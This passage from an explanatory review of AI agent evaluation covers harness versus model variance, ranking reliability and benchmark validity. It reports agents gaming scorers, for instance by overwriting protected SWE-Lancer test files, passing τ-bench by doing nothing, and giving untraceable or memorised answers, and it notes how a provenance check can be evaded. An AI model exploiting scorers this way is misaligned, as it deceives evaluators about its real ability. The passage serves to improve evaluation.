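In this equation, the model part is the variance of the models' averages over all harnesses, and the harness part is the variance of the harnesses' averages over all models. The interaction is what remains. Their grid on SWE-bench Verified gave these scores:

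| Model | Minimal harness | Middle harness | Full harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

GLM-5.1 averages 58.2, and the full harness adds 5.1 points on average. If the model and harness didn't interact, GLM-5.1 would have scored about 63.2 with the full harness. It scored 65.5, so the interaction accounts for the extra 2.3 points.

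The harness variance (HV), averaged over the models, is 18.5 squared points, and the model variance (MV), averaged over the harnesses, is 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. However, *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) proves that each of these averages also includes the interaction between model and harness. When the three parts are separated, the harness accounts for 88% of the variance in the table's scores, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

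These shares depend heavily on which models and harnesses were tested. Zhang and colleagues chose three models that were almost level on a coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, and deliberately made the harnesses different. Near-equal models and very unequal harnesses will always produce a high ratio of HV to MV. Without the minimal harness, the ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.3. They don't present 7.8 as universal, and they acknowledge that HV depends on which harnesses an evaluator samples.

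The grid also contains six ranking reversals, in which one model beats another in one harness and loses to it in a second. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine places where a reversal could occur. At most six can occur together, because one model in each pair must win in at least two of the three harnesses. But if the three models were exactly equal, chance alone would produce 4.5 reversals on average. Two of the leads behind these reversals are only half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. The models' averages differ by less than two points, no more than the interaction alone would produce. The reversals therefore mostly confirm that the three models were tied.

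Zhang and colleagues cite another reversal, from SWE-bench Pro, as a visible interaction between model and harness. Adding the WarpGrep search assistant changed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. But WarpGrep's gains differed by only about 0.1 points between the models, so there was almost no interaction. The order could change only if the two models were within about 0.1 points of each other, or if only one of them had the assistant.

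### Other grids

Wang and colleagues ran a larger study, testing five open-weight models in each of five harnesses as released, including Codex and Claude Code. Each combination attempted 107 medical tasks three times, for 8,025 runs in total. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. HV was smaller than MV on every kind of task, with HV-to-MV ratios from 0.18 on clinical calculations to 0.64 on finding facts in long patient histories.

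When Wang and colleagues kept only three of the five models, the ratio on patient histories rose from 0.64 to 1.45. The harnesses and tasks were the same, so dropping two models was enough to change which variance was larger.

This grid doesn't refute the thesis, because its models aren't equally capable and Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to comparable ones. They propose a fair test, which is to run long tasks with comparable models and see whether average MV exceeds average HV. But they have no independent definition of "comparable". They judge it from leaderboard scores, which also depend on harnesses, as they acknowledge. Unless someone fixes the definition in advance, a defender of the thesis can answer any unfavourable result by saying that the models weren't comparable.

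*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) estimates the same two influences, harness and model, from public SWE-bench submissions. It estimates a gap of 37.6 points between the best and worst harness, and 47.9 points between the best and worst model. The paper concludes only that the two effects are of the same order, and even this rests on little data, because the fit estimates 16 quantities from 20 scores. The harnesses also changed over time. One developer submitted nominally the same harness with the same model three times, and the submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

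*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a pre-registered experiment, gives better evidence that the harness affects some strong models more than others. It tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. One harness was a plain loop of action and result, and the other two had the model plan first. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the harness, but at the harder level the gap between the best and worst harness was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 if those runs count as failures. The plain loop also had different web tools from the other two, so planning may not explain the whole difference. Even so, switching from the plain loop to a planning harness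 would have raised Opus's score far more than GPT-5.5's.

### How to measure the reliability of a ranking

Generalizability theory separates lasting differences between models from differences that arise from the test conditions, such as the harness. A harness that lowers every model's score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged, but one that favors a particular model can change the ranking.

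For a ranking of models, Hardy and colleagues define reliability as

R = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mt)/n_t + σ²(mh)/n_h + σ²(res)/(n_t · n_h)],

where n_t is the number of tasks, n_h is the number of harnesses, and

- σ²(m) is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses;
- σ²(mt) is the model-task variance, which is large when some models do better on some tasks and other models on others;
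- σ²(mh) is the model-harness variance, the interaction discussed above;
- σ²(res) is the residual, which includes luck from run to run.

R, which lies between 0 and 1, is the squared correlation between the models' observed scores and the average scores they would get across all acceptable tasks and harnesses. The harness's average effect doesn't affect R, because it shifts every model's score equally. Zhang and colleagues' thesis could therefore be true even if a leaderboard that uses one harness ranks models well.

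Take an invented leaderboard where the model, model-task and model-harness variances are all 1. Hardy and colleagues work in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and on that scale the residual variance is fixed at π²/3, or 3.29. With 50 tasks and 2 harnesses,

R = 1 / (1 + 1/50 + 1/2 + 3.29/100) ≈ 0.64.

With two harnesses and unlimited tasks, the terms containing n_t vanish, and R rises only to 1/1.5, or about 0.67. With four harnesses and 50 tasks, R is about 0.78. Adding two harnesses improves the ranking far more than adding any number of tasks, because extra tasks only make the measurement of each model's fit with the same two harnesses more precise. With a single harness, R can't exceed 0.50.

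In a ranking of systems, harness variance and model-harness variance count as signal, so they move into the numerator of the reliability ratio. Only the terms that shrink with more tasks still count as noise. If the harness variance and task-harness variance in the invented example are also 1, the reliability of ranking systems on 50 tasks is 3/3.11, or about 0.97.

### Reliable for systems, less so for models

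Hardy and colleagues applied this method to 29,923 task attempts from HAL's nine benchmarks, covering 13 harnesses and 54 models. They count each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Harnesses | R for systems | R for models | R for models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
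| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Code repair | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
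| AssistantBench | Web research | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Tasks on live websites | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10 (on τ-bench Airline), and by 0.005 on Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks.

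Hardy and colleagues also estimate how well two randomly chosen harnesses would agree on the order of the models. Agreement is 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947) and 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577). At the lower end of the Online-Mind2Web interval, a ranking from one harness would predict almost nothing about the ranking from another.

The low reliability figures for models describe a ranking made in one harness. Hardy and colleagues' variance estimates reproduce the figures in the table only when n_h, the number of harnesses in the formula, is 1. Averaging over several harnesses would make the ranking more reliable. On GAIA, using four would raise the reliability from 0.32 to around 0.65, if the estimated interaction is correct.

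Scores can be unreliable even when the ranking is reliable. Whether an agent meets a rule such as "deploy any agent above 70%" depends on the harness's average effect on scores, which doesn't change the ranking. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and concluded that HAL's data can't support claims about absolute scores.

### Pooling benchmarks

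Someone who wants to rank models on agentic work in general can combine benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the ranking's reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

Their variance estimates show where the gain comes from. The lasting difference between models has a variance of 0.61. Three sources of noise remain however many tasks there are: a model's fit with a particular benchmark (0.27), its fit with a particular harness (0.13), and its fit with a particular combination of the two (0.30). With one benchmark and one harness, these add up to 0.70, which gives a reliability of about 0.46. With nine benchmarks and one harness, the two variances that involve the benchmark shrink to a ninth, but the harness variance stays at 0.13 because only more harnesses reduce it. The total noise falls to about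 0.19, and the reliability rises to about 0.76. These results differ slightly from the published figures because of the task-related terms and rounding.

Pooling could also save money. The full set of HAL evaluations cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues project that a balanced design would be about as reliable for $19,000, and that 14 tasks per benchmark would reach a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. To check this, they repeatedly drew 15 random tasks per benchmark from the existing data. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, and the same model came first in 83% of the draws. This confirms that many of the tasks are redundant, but not that the ranking would hold in other harnesses, since every draw used the same ones.

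A pooled ranking covers a broader range of tasks than most leaderboards. A company looking for a model to repair code gains little from a more reliable ranking that gives equal weight to airline bookings and competitive programming. The result also depends heavily on CORE-Bench Hard. Without that benchmark, the pooled ranking falls below the level of signal that Hardy and colleagues use as a reference for telling models apart.

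### How far to trust these estimates

The pooled data don't show clearly whether models or harnesses matter more overall. On the log-odds scale, the estimated standard deviation is 0.78 between models and 0.79 between harnesses, and the probability that either is truly larger is about 50%. These results neither support nor contradict the claim that the harness usually dominates. The 95% interval for harnesses runs from 0.06, almost no effect, to 1.74, more than twice the estimate for models. HAL's 54 models also vary widely in ability, whereas the thesis concerns models that are nearly equal.

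The interval is wide because the data contain so few harnesses. Each benchmark has two or three, and 11 of the 13 harnesses appear on only one benchmark. USACO has 13 models but only 14 combinations of model and harness, so just one model ran in both harnesses, and nearly all of the analysis's conclusions about harnesses on USACO come from statistical assumptions. The share of variance assigned to the harness also depends on the statistical method. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, it ranges from 7% to 65% across the five methods Hardy and colleagues tried.

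Switching between HAL's generalist and specialist harnesses probably changes the gaps between models' scores more than switching among three mature coding products would. If only mature products count as acceptable alternatives, model rankings are probably more reliable than they appear in the table. Neither paper includes the data needed to estimate how much more reliable.

Rankings across a wide range of models are more reliable than rankings of close rivals. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that changing the harness on eight benchmarks changed the models' scores but roughly preserved their order. It suggests that harnesses tuned to one family of models may be too few to change the overall order. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve harnesses, ranked five models in both OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The ranks moved most among the middle models.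 Results averaged over the two harnesses distinguished seven of the ten pairs of models. In HAL, too, the order of many neighbouring models is close to random.

Small experiments tend to overstate such ranking reversals. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku in one harness, tied with Claude Sonnet in another and came last in a third. But the experiment used only 15 tasks, and Sonnet's score went from 73% to 87% in a rerun with nothing changed. *Finding the Right Fit* reports that model rankings change with the kind of task, but it ran each task only once and didn't fully match the models' settings and budgets.

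### One harness for every model

The simplest remedy is to run every model in the same harness. Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for this purpose, and the SEAL leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro also uses a single harness. Zhang and colleagues accept this as one of two valid ways to compare models, provided the ranking is taken to hold only for the harness used.

No harness is neutral between models. On the hardest tasks that Liu and Han used, each of the three harnesses scored highest with two of the seven models, and there was a tie on the seventh. Wang and colleagues built a harness in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. When they removed the tool that keeps a written plan in front of the model, GPT-OSS-120B lost 18 points on web browser tasks, nearly its whole score, and worked for a median of 63 turns instead of 176.5. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score didn't change. A standard harness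 would therefore favour GPT-OSS-120B if it included a planning tool and Qwen if it didn't.

The tool format can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that required the model to search for a tool and then call it through a separate command. Both models tended to call the tool directly by name, which the harness rejected. On clinical calculations, Qwen used three times as many tokens and got the same score. GPT-OSS-120B scored lower on all four kinds of task, by up to 15 points. A model trained on that format by its developer would presumably have avoided this problem.

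### A grid of harnesses

The other method that Zhang and colleagues accept is to run every model in several harnesses, with at least two models and two harnesses. They want evaluators to report HV, MV, their ratio, the number of ranking reversals and the size of the interaction between model and harness. Hardy and colleagues also recommend using several harnesses when the goal is to rank the models themselves. The results show which model does best on average across those harnesses and how much the ranking depends on the choice of harness.

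Averaging a model's scores across harnesses favours models that work reasonably well in all of them. A model that fails badly in one harness, as Qwen3.8-27B did in Goose, gets a lower average even if nobody would use that combination. The average also depends on which harnesses the evaluator includes. An average over three similar coding products and one research prototype would mostly measure how well a model suits coding products.

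Each extra harness adds another full set of runs, but the cost can be modest when there are few tasks. Zhang and colleagues' grid cost $216 for 1,800 attempts. On a fixed budget, it would often be better to use fewer tasks and more harnesses, as the invented example showed.

Grids can also show why scores differ. For clinical calculations and patient histories, Wang and colleagues recorded how often each system gave any answer. On the questions a model answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points between harnesses, while the share of questions it answered differed by up to 54 points. Many of the score differences therefore came from runs that ended without a usable answer, which a leaderboard could show by reporting the two figures separately.

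### Each model in its best harness

Researchers who study what AI models could do if used well instead treat a score as a lower bound on the model's ability, since a better harness might bring out more. Starace calls the difference between the score and that ability the elicitation gap, and argues that a score from a single harness doesn't measure it. On this view, each model should run in whichever harness suits it best, to find the most it can currently do.

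This favours models that have received more engineering work. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its time-horizon study and did less for the others. Models tested in many harnesses also have an advantage. With run-to-run noise of 1.5 points, a model's best score from seven equally suitable harnesses will be about 2 points above its true level on average, while a model tested in only one harness gets no such increase.

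An evaluator can remove that bonus by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. Yao and colleagues use held-out tasks this way to compare picking a single harness for all models with picking a harness for each model.

### Disclosure alone

The least demanding option is to let everyone use any harness but require them to describe it. Zhang and colleagues propose a Harness Card with seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. The card for their own full harness lists settings such as a limit of 50 steps, a context cap of 32,000 tokens and three attempts at a failed tool call. They consider the card a minimum requirement and still want a fixed harness or a grid whenever someone compares models.

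A card identifies the system that produced a score, which is enough for someone who plans to deploy that system and helps anyone trying to replicate the result. It doesn't separate the model's contribution from the harness's. If two systems differ in both model and harness, a reader with both cards can see those differences but can't tell how much each one affected the scores.

Disclosure favours developers who can afford to build a strong harness, since they only have to describe the harness and keep its full advantage. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure may not stop people from choosing a harness to inflate their model's score. Companies that sell their harness also have a commercial reason to keep the description vague.

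## How do researchers check that a score measures what it claims to measure?

A ranking can stay the same in every harness and still rank models on the wrong thing. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They call the attribute a test is meant to measure its construct, and they say the test has construct validity if it measures that attribute. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that a test needs this kind of validation whenever people read it as "a measure of some attribute or quality which is not 'operationally defined'". The number of SWE-bench tasks an agent solved is operationally defined, because the counting procedure settles what the number means. Reading that number as a measure of the agent's skill as a software engineer requires construct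 validation, because that skill is not operationally defined.

Psychologists gather several kinds of evidence that a score reflects the skill it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists three types of validity evidence, including criterion validity and content validity. Criterion validity is whether scores correlate with an outside measure of the same thing, such as results in real use. Content validity is whether the tasks cover the whole construct or only the parts that are easy to measure. The paper cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities in a taxonomy from the EU AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to hallucinate, and none concerned self-replication or evading human oversight. A good average on those questions is no evidence about the missing capabilities, even if the scoring is accurate.

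Benchmark developers often skip checking this. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. Slightly under half came with neither an argument nor data to support their validity.

### Two equivalences

For agents, Zhu and colleagues reduce the problem to a chain of two equivalences:

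the agent has the ability ⇔ the agent solves the task ⇔ the scorer reports success.

Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It fails when an agent can use a shortcut that doesn't require the ability, or when a broken environment makes a capable agent fail. Outcome validity fails when the scorer accepts a wrong result or rejects a right one. Shortcuts and lenient scorers raise scores, while broken tasks and overly strict scorers lower them, so these errors can offset each other and produce a plausible average.

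The chain starts from an ability the developers have already named, so it can't show whether repairing Python projects is a good stand-in for software engineering in general. Zhu and colleagues want developers to address that in the benchmark's documentation by stating which ability they are testing and why the tasks reflect it.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a list of 43 checks. Ten concern task validity, including whether the agent can reach the reference answers and whether leftovers from one task can affect the next. Twenty concern outcome validity and depend on the type of scorer. If the scorer searches the reply for the right answer, one check is whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. The remaining 13 concern reporting, including confidence intervals, baselines and known flaws.

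"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" presents a checklist for judging benchmarks. The researchers drew it from their experience, published problems and 17 benchmarks that major AI developers used between January 2024 and March 2025. They then applied it to ten open-source benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GAIA and τ-bench. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had limitations in reporting. The developers of eight didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their benchmarks' designs.

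The counts don't show how serious the faults are, since a benchmark with a small fault counts the same as one that an agent can defeat completely. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran experiments to measure the effects, which differ enormously:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files, even though these are in a password-protected archive | Up to 100% without solving any task |
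| KernelBench | Random tests of graphics-chip code vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The scorer ignores irrelevant extra text, and its LLM judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

These findings describe the benchmarks as they stood in 2025, and Zhu and colleagues warn that later versions may differ.

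The record of repairs is clearer for two other benchmarks, one of which is τ-bench. The empty agent scores 38% on its airline tasks because the scorer passes an agent on an impossible request whenever the database hasn't changed, whether the agent gave a well-reasoned refusal or crashed. Another 2% of the airline tasks require the reply to include text from the database, so an agent that prints the entire database passes them too.

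In its *τ³-Bench* announcement, Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, describes a broad set of corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, many prompted by outside audits. The corrections remove wrong expected actions and ambiguities and tighten the scoring. The announcement doesn't say whether an agent can still pass by doing nothing.

The HAL leaderboard instead offers two versions of the benchmark. *τ-bench (airline, original)* has all 50 tasks, with a warning that 24 have known faults, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* has only the other 26. The excluded tasks have wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the airline's policy, ambiguous descriptions or dates in the past. HAL doesn't list passing by doing nothing as a reason for exclusion, so the clean version may still include tasks with that fault. Hardy and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.944 for ranking systems on all 50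 tasks, so a ranking can evidently be very reliable even when nearly half the tasks are faulty.

The other repaired benchmark is CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent inserts a SLEEP command into a database query and infers secret data from how long the reply takes. The original scorer only searched the database log for a SLEEP command, so an agent could pass by writing one anywhere in the query, whether or not it ran. This flaw raised scores by 32.5 points. In another attack, the agent had to make the application contact a forbidden server, but it could pass by contacting the server itself. Fixing this lowered success rates by 10 points. Zhu and colleagues fixed both faults while the benchmark was still in development, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement.

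### A benchmark that a script could pass

ComtradeBench tests whether an agent can collect data from an unreliable source. The agent must download every page of a simulated trade database, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records with a description and a log. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

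In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, the ComtradeBench team found that the harness did nearly everything the benchmark was supposed to test. It retried failed requests, went through the pages, removed duplicates and summary rows, and submitted the result. The model mostly supplied details, such as which query to run. Two unrelated open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, received exactly the same score on every run of one multi-page task.

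Next they examined the scorer, which awarded up to 100 points under six headings but never compared the submitted records with the true ones. Under "correctness", it compared the number of submitted rows with the number the agent had declared. Under "robustness", it gave credit for logging a retry but not for recovering the data.

To confirm that the scorer was effectively grading the description and log, the team submitted three files with the same style of description and log. The correct records scored 0.987 out of 1. A file of 2,345 invented records also scored 0.987, and an empty file scored 0.648. On another task, correct records with a contradictory description lost 0.398.

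### The two-by-two experiment

The team then changed the harness and the scorer separately and together. In the slim harness, the model makes all the decisions and writes out the final records itself. The new scorer compares those records with the true ones using F₁, a standard measure that combines precision (the share of submitted records that are right) with recall (the share of true records that the agent submitted):

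F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that submits two thirds of the true records and no wrong ones gets 2 × 1 × 0.667 / 1.667, or 0.80. Seven models each attempted a task with duplicate records five times in each harness, and both scorers graded every attempt. In the original harness, all seven models got 0.987 from the original scorer and an F₁ of 1.000. In the slim harness, their scores differed:

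| Model | Slim harness, original scorer | Slim harness, F₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Only the last column shows which models did the task correctly. Replacing only the scorer changes every 0.987 to 1.000. The new scorer is accurate, but all seven models submitted identical files because the harness had produced them. Replacing only the harness separates the models, but the original scorer then misgrades them. Four models whose records were all correct score between 0.768 and 0.948, and Llama scores 0.523 without a single correct record.

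On the repaired version, average scores over five tasks with ten runs each ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama and Qwen. The repair also made individual failures easy to explain. For example, GPT-4o always began the duplicates task by requesting page 0, although the pages start at 1. Of 30 runs, it succeeded in the 14 where it later tried another page number and failed in the 16 where it kept requesting page 0.

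The repair made the task partly a test of how much text a model can produce, because the model has to write out every record in a single reply. Llama fetched about 83% of the rows in an intermediate harness but submitted nothing usable in the slim one, so its score of zero there doesn't mean that it handled the faults badly. On a task with 750 records, the limit on reply length capped F₁ at 0.26 for some models and 0.46 for others, and the team excluded that task from its main results.

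An invalid scorer can also mislead researchers who take statistical precautions. The team had preregistered a prediction that steadily worsening faults would harm agents more than constant faults of the same average severity. Under the original scorer, GPT-5 showed a small but significant effect (0.011, p = 0.034), which met the criterion they had set. The effect was practically zero when measured against the true records.

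### Who has to make the decisions?

The team derives a general condition from this case. Let D_claimed be the decisions that a benchmark is supposed to test and D_model the decisions that its harness leaves to the model. People can read the score as evidence about the model only if

D_claimed ⊆ D_model,

meaning that the model makes every decision under test. If the harness makes some of them, there are two remedies. The developers can hand those decisions back to the model, or they can relabel the score as the performance of the whole system. The second remedy costs nothing and is often the better choice, since a company that buys a data-collection agent benefits from a harness that retries failed requests on its own.

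The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the decision also has to make a difference. In the intermediate harness, the models' only relevant choice was whether to retry or skip a failed request. They never skipped one in 120 runs, so more runs of that test couldn't have revealed anything about their judgement.

The team also audited τ-bench, and its scorer passed. They replayed a recorded success, which scored 1, and then altered a database entry in one copy and a required answer in another. Both altered copies scored 0. But switching between τ-bench's four harnesses changed GPT-4o's average reward from 0.667 to 0.400, and the ReAct harness gave the lowest score for all three models tested. The team therefore concludes that a τ-bench score describes a model and harness together.

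That conclusion is reasonable, but 0.267 is weak evidence for it. It is 4 of 15 tasks with one attempt each, which isn't statistically significant (p = 0.289). A gap between harnesses also doesn't show that one of them made decisions for the model, because they may only have handled errors differently. In τ-bench, the tool-calling harness ends the run when the model sends a badly formed call, but ReAct doesn't.

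### Baselines and planted errors

The simplest checks use no AI. Researchers run a do-nothing agent to see how much of the score requires no action, and a simple script to see how much requires no intelligence. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the ComtradeBench team found that a do-nothing agent passes 5 of 115 (about 4%), close to the 6% that Zhu and colleagues report. A benchmark with a high baseline can still be useful if people know about the baseline. For example, developers can separately report results on the impossible airline requests, which an agent can pass by doing nothing.

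A script can also help rule out a false explanation for a drop in scores. A follow-up experiment on ComtradeBench limited the number of requests and, in the runs with worsening faults, lowered the limit partway through. All three models scored 0.046 to 0.087 lower in those runs, and a script that always retries scored 0.096 lower. Most of the models' loss therefore came from having too few requests left to fetch every page, rather than from making worse decisions under growing pressure.

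A low baseline score doesn't prove that a benchmark is valid, though, because some shortcuts are available only to capable agents. For example, an agent can raise its SWE-Lancer score by overwriting the tests, but an empty agent can't find them, so running one doesn't expose this flaw. A benchmark can therefore pass this check when it is released and still be exploited a year later by more capable agents.

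Researchers can test a scorer directly by giving it answers with planted errors. The ComtradeBench team ran five prepared answers for each of 400 entries in the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software functions correctly. The scorer accepted the correct call and rejected the wrong ones in every case. The team also classified the scorers of nine benchmarks, mostly by running such tests or reading the code. Six mainly checked the actual outcome. Only ComtradeBench's scorer relied on form alone, which made it unusually bad.

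This method catches only the errors that someone thinks to plant. KernelBench already ran each program on random inputs, but nobody had varied the shape of the data. SWE-bench's tests have similar gaps. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct patch. They also report that weak tests had put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong place, because the leading systems had such similar scores.

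### Checking LLM judges against people

When a benchmark uses an LLM judge, researchers usually check it by comparing its verdicts with human ones. Planted errors are not enough, because the judge has to interpret whatever agents do. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs of agents operating phone apps and had two to four people label each as a success or failure. They tested six judging methods with five language models each. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. A simple method that showed the model up to 48 screenshots did about as well as more elaborate ones, and often better.

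Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge tends to reject successes or accept failures. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of these 48 runs were successes that it had rejected, often because it relied too heavily on the last screenshot. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures that it had accepted, often because it missed a condition in the task, such as a requirement that a parking lot be the nearest one.

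A little algebra shows what such errors do to a score. Suppose an agent's true success rate is p, and the judge accepts a share t of real successes and a share f of failures. The measured rate is

q = tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, an agent that truly succeeds 20% of the time appears to succeed 34% of the time, and one that truly succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed 76% of the time. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 42. If t and f were the same for every agent, their ranking would stay the same, apart from random variation. Rankings become systematically wrong when a judge is more lenient towards some agents than others. In the phone study, differences in judge quality moved agents by up to 13 places, although the most accurate judge reproduced the human ranking almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97).

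Human labels can be wrong too. Any two annotators agreed on 88.4% of the runs before they discussed the disputed ones, so a judge with 91% accuracy is close to the point where its remaining errors may come from the labels as much as from the judge. A validated judge may also do worse on new material. When Wang and colleagues used five benchmarks to pick the best of their 30 judges and tested it on a sixth, its rank ranged from first to ninth. Judges of an agent's memory need their own validation for the same reason.

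People may also mean different things by success. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates three questions about a customer-service run: whether the agent handled the task, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to commit to an action. An agent might give a customer the correct refund without first checking their identity. A judge that agrees with people about the refund may still be unreliable on whether the agent followed the policy.

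### How did the agent succeed?

A correct result can be poor evidence of ability if the agent reached it by an unintended route. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks for such successes. They call a score misleading only if the benchmark exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the scorer gives credit for the result. If an agent opens a file of answers but doesn't use them, the second condition isn't met, so they don't count its score as misleading.

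One task in AutoLab, a benchmark of research problems, is to produce an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. The best known solution, which has 60 comparisons, is publicly documented. The agent gave that solution with no sign of having searched for it, and got full marks. Shao and colleagues count this result as misleading because the task was supposed to test discovery. The same answer would have been excellent if the task had been to supply a good sorting network.

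The audit found such shortcuts in 67.0% of the runs on Frontier Science and 66.7% of the AutoLab tasks. Where researchers could compare a score with one obtained without the shortcut, the two differed by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because only some cases allowed this comparison, the differences don't show how much a typical benchmark score is inflated. An LLM judge makes the initial decisions, and automatic checks then confirm that the evidence it cites exists, but the judge can still overlook a shortcut.

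*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter standard, under which a pass must meet four requirements: the scorer gives the same verdict when rerun, the answer can be traced to the agent's work, the agent hasn't made a serious false claim about the result, and five repeated runs end the same way. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, 19 of 84 passes met all four, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 76 of 180 did.

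The remaining passes did not all fail the checks because agents cheated. On Terminal-Bench, 68 of the 180 passes failed because repeated runs had different outcomes, which is a reliability problem. The check on where the answer came from rejected 19 passes there, compared with 31 of 84 on Agents' Last Exam, and both counts include runs where the check was inconclusive. Terminal-Bench tasks mostly require working code, so they offer fewer answers to copy or invent.

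To trace an answer, Sediqin and colleagues look for each value in the output of the agent's commands and in the files it read. If a correct value appears in neither, the agent may have remembered it, guessed it or worked it out in reasoning that the record doesn't include. They call such a pass "gamed", but note that this doesn't establish an intention to cheat. When they planted correct answers without a source in 38 runs, the check flagged 36. But it is easy to evade. When a script had written the planted answer, the check flagged only 2 of 45 runs.

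*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) proposes changing the evidence in a task to test whether an agent derives its answer or remembers it. If the data support answer A, researchers give the same agent one version that supports B and another with the decisive data removed. An agent that works from the data should answer B on the first version and stop asserting A on the second. An agent that remembers the answer will keep saying A, and a benchmark that still has A as its key will mark it right. This test provides stronger evidence than a record of the agent's steps, but it takes much more work because someone has to alter each task without making it inconsistent.

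### Comparison with other benchmarks

Psychologists also check a test against other tests. Scores should correlate strongly with tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of different ones (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to 53 models on 56 benchmarks. None were agent benchmarks, because each task required only a single reply.

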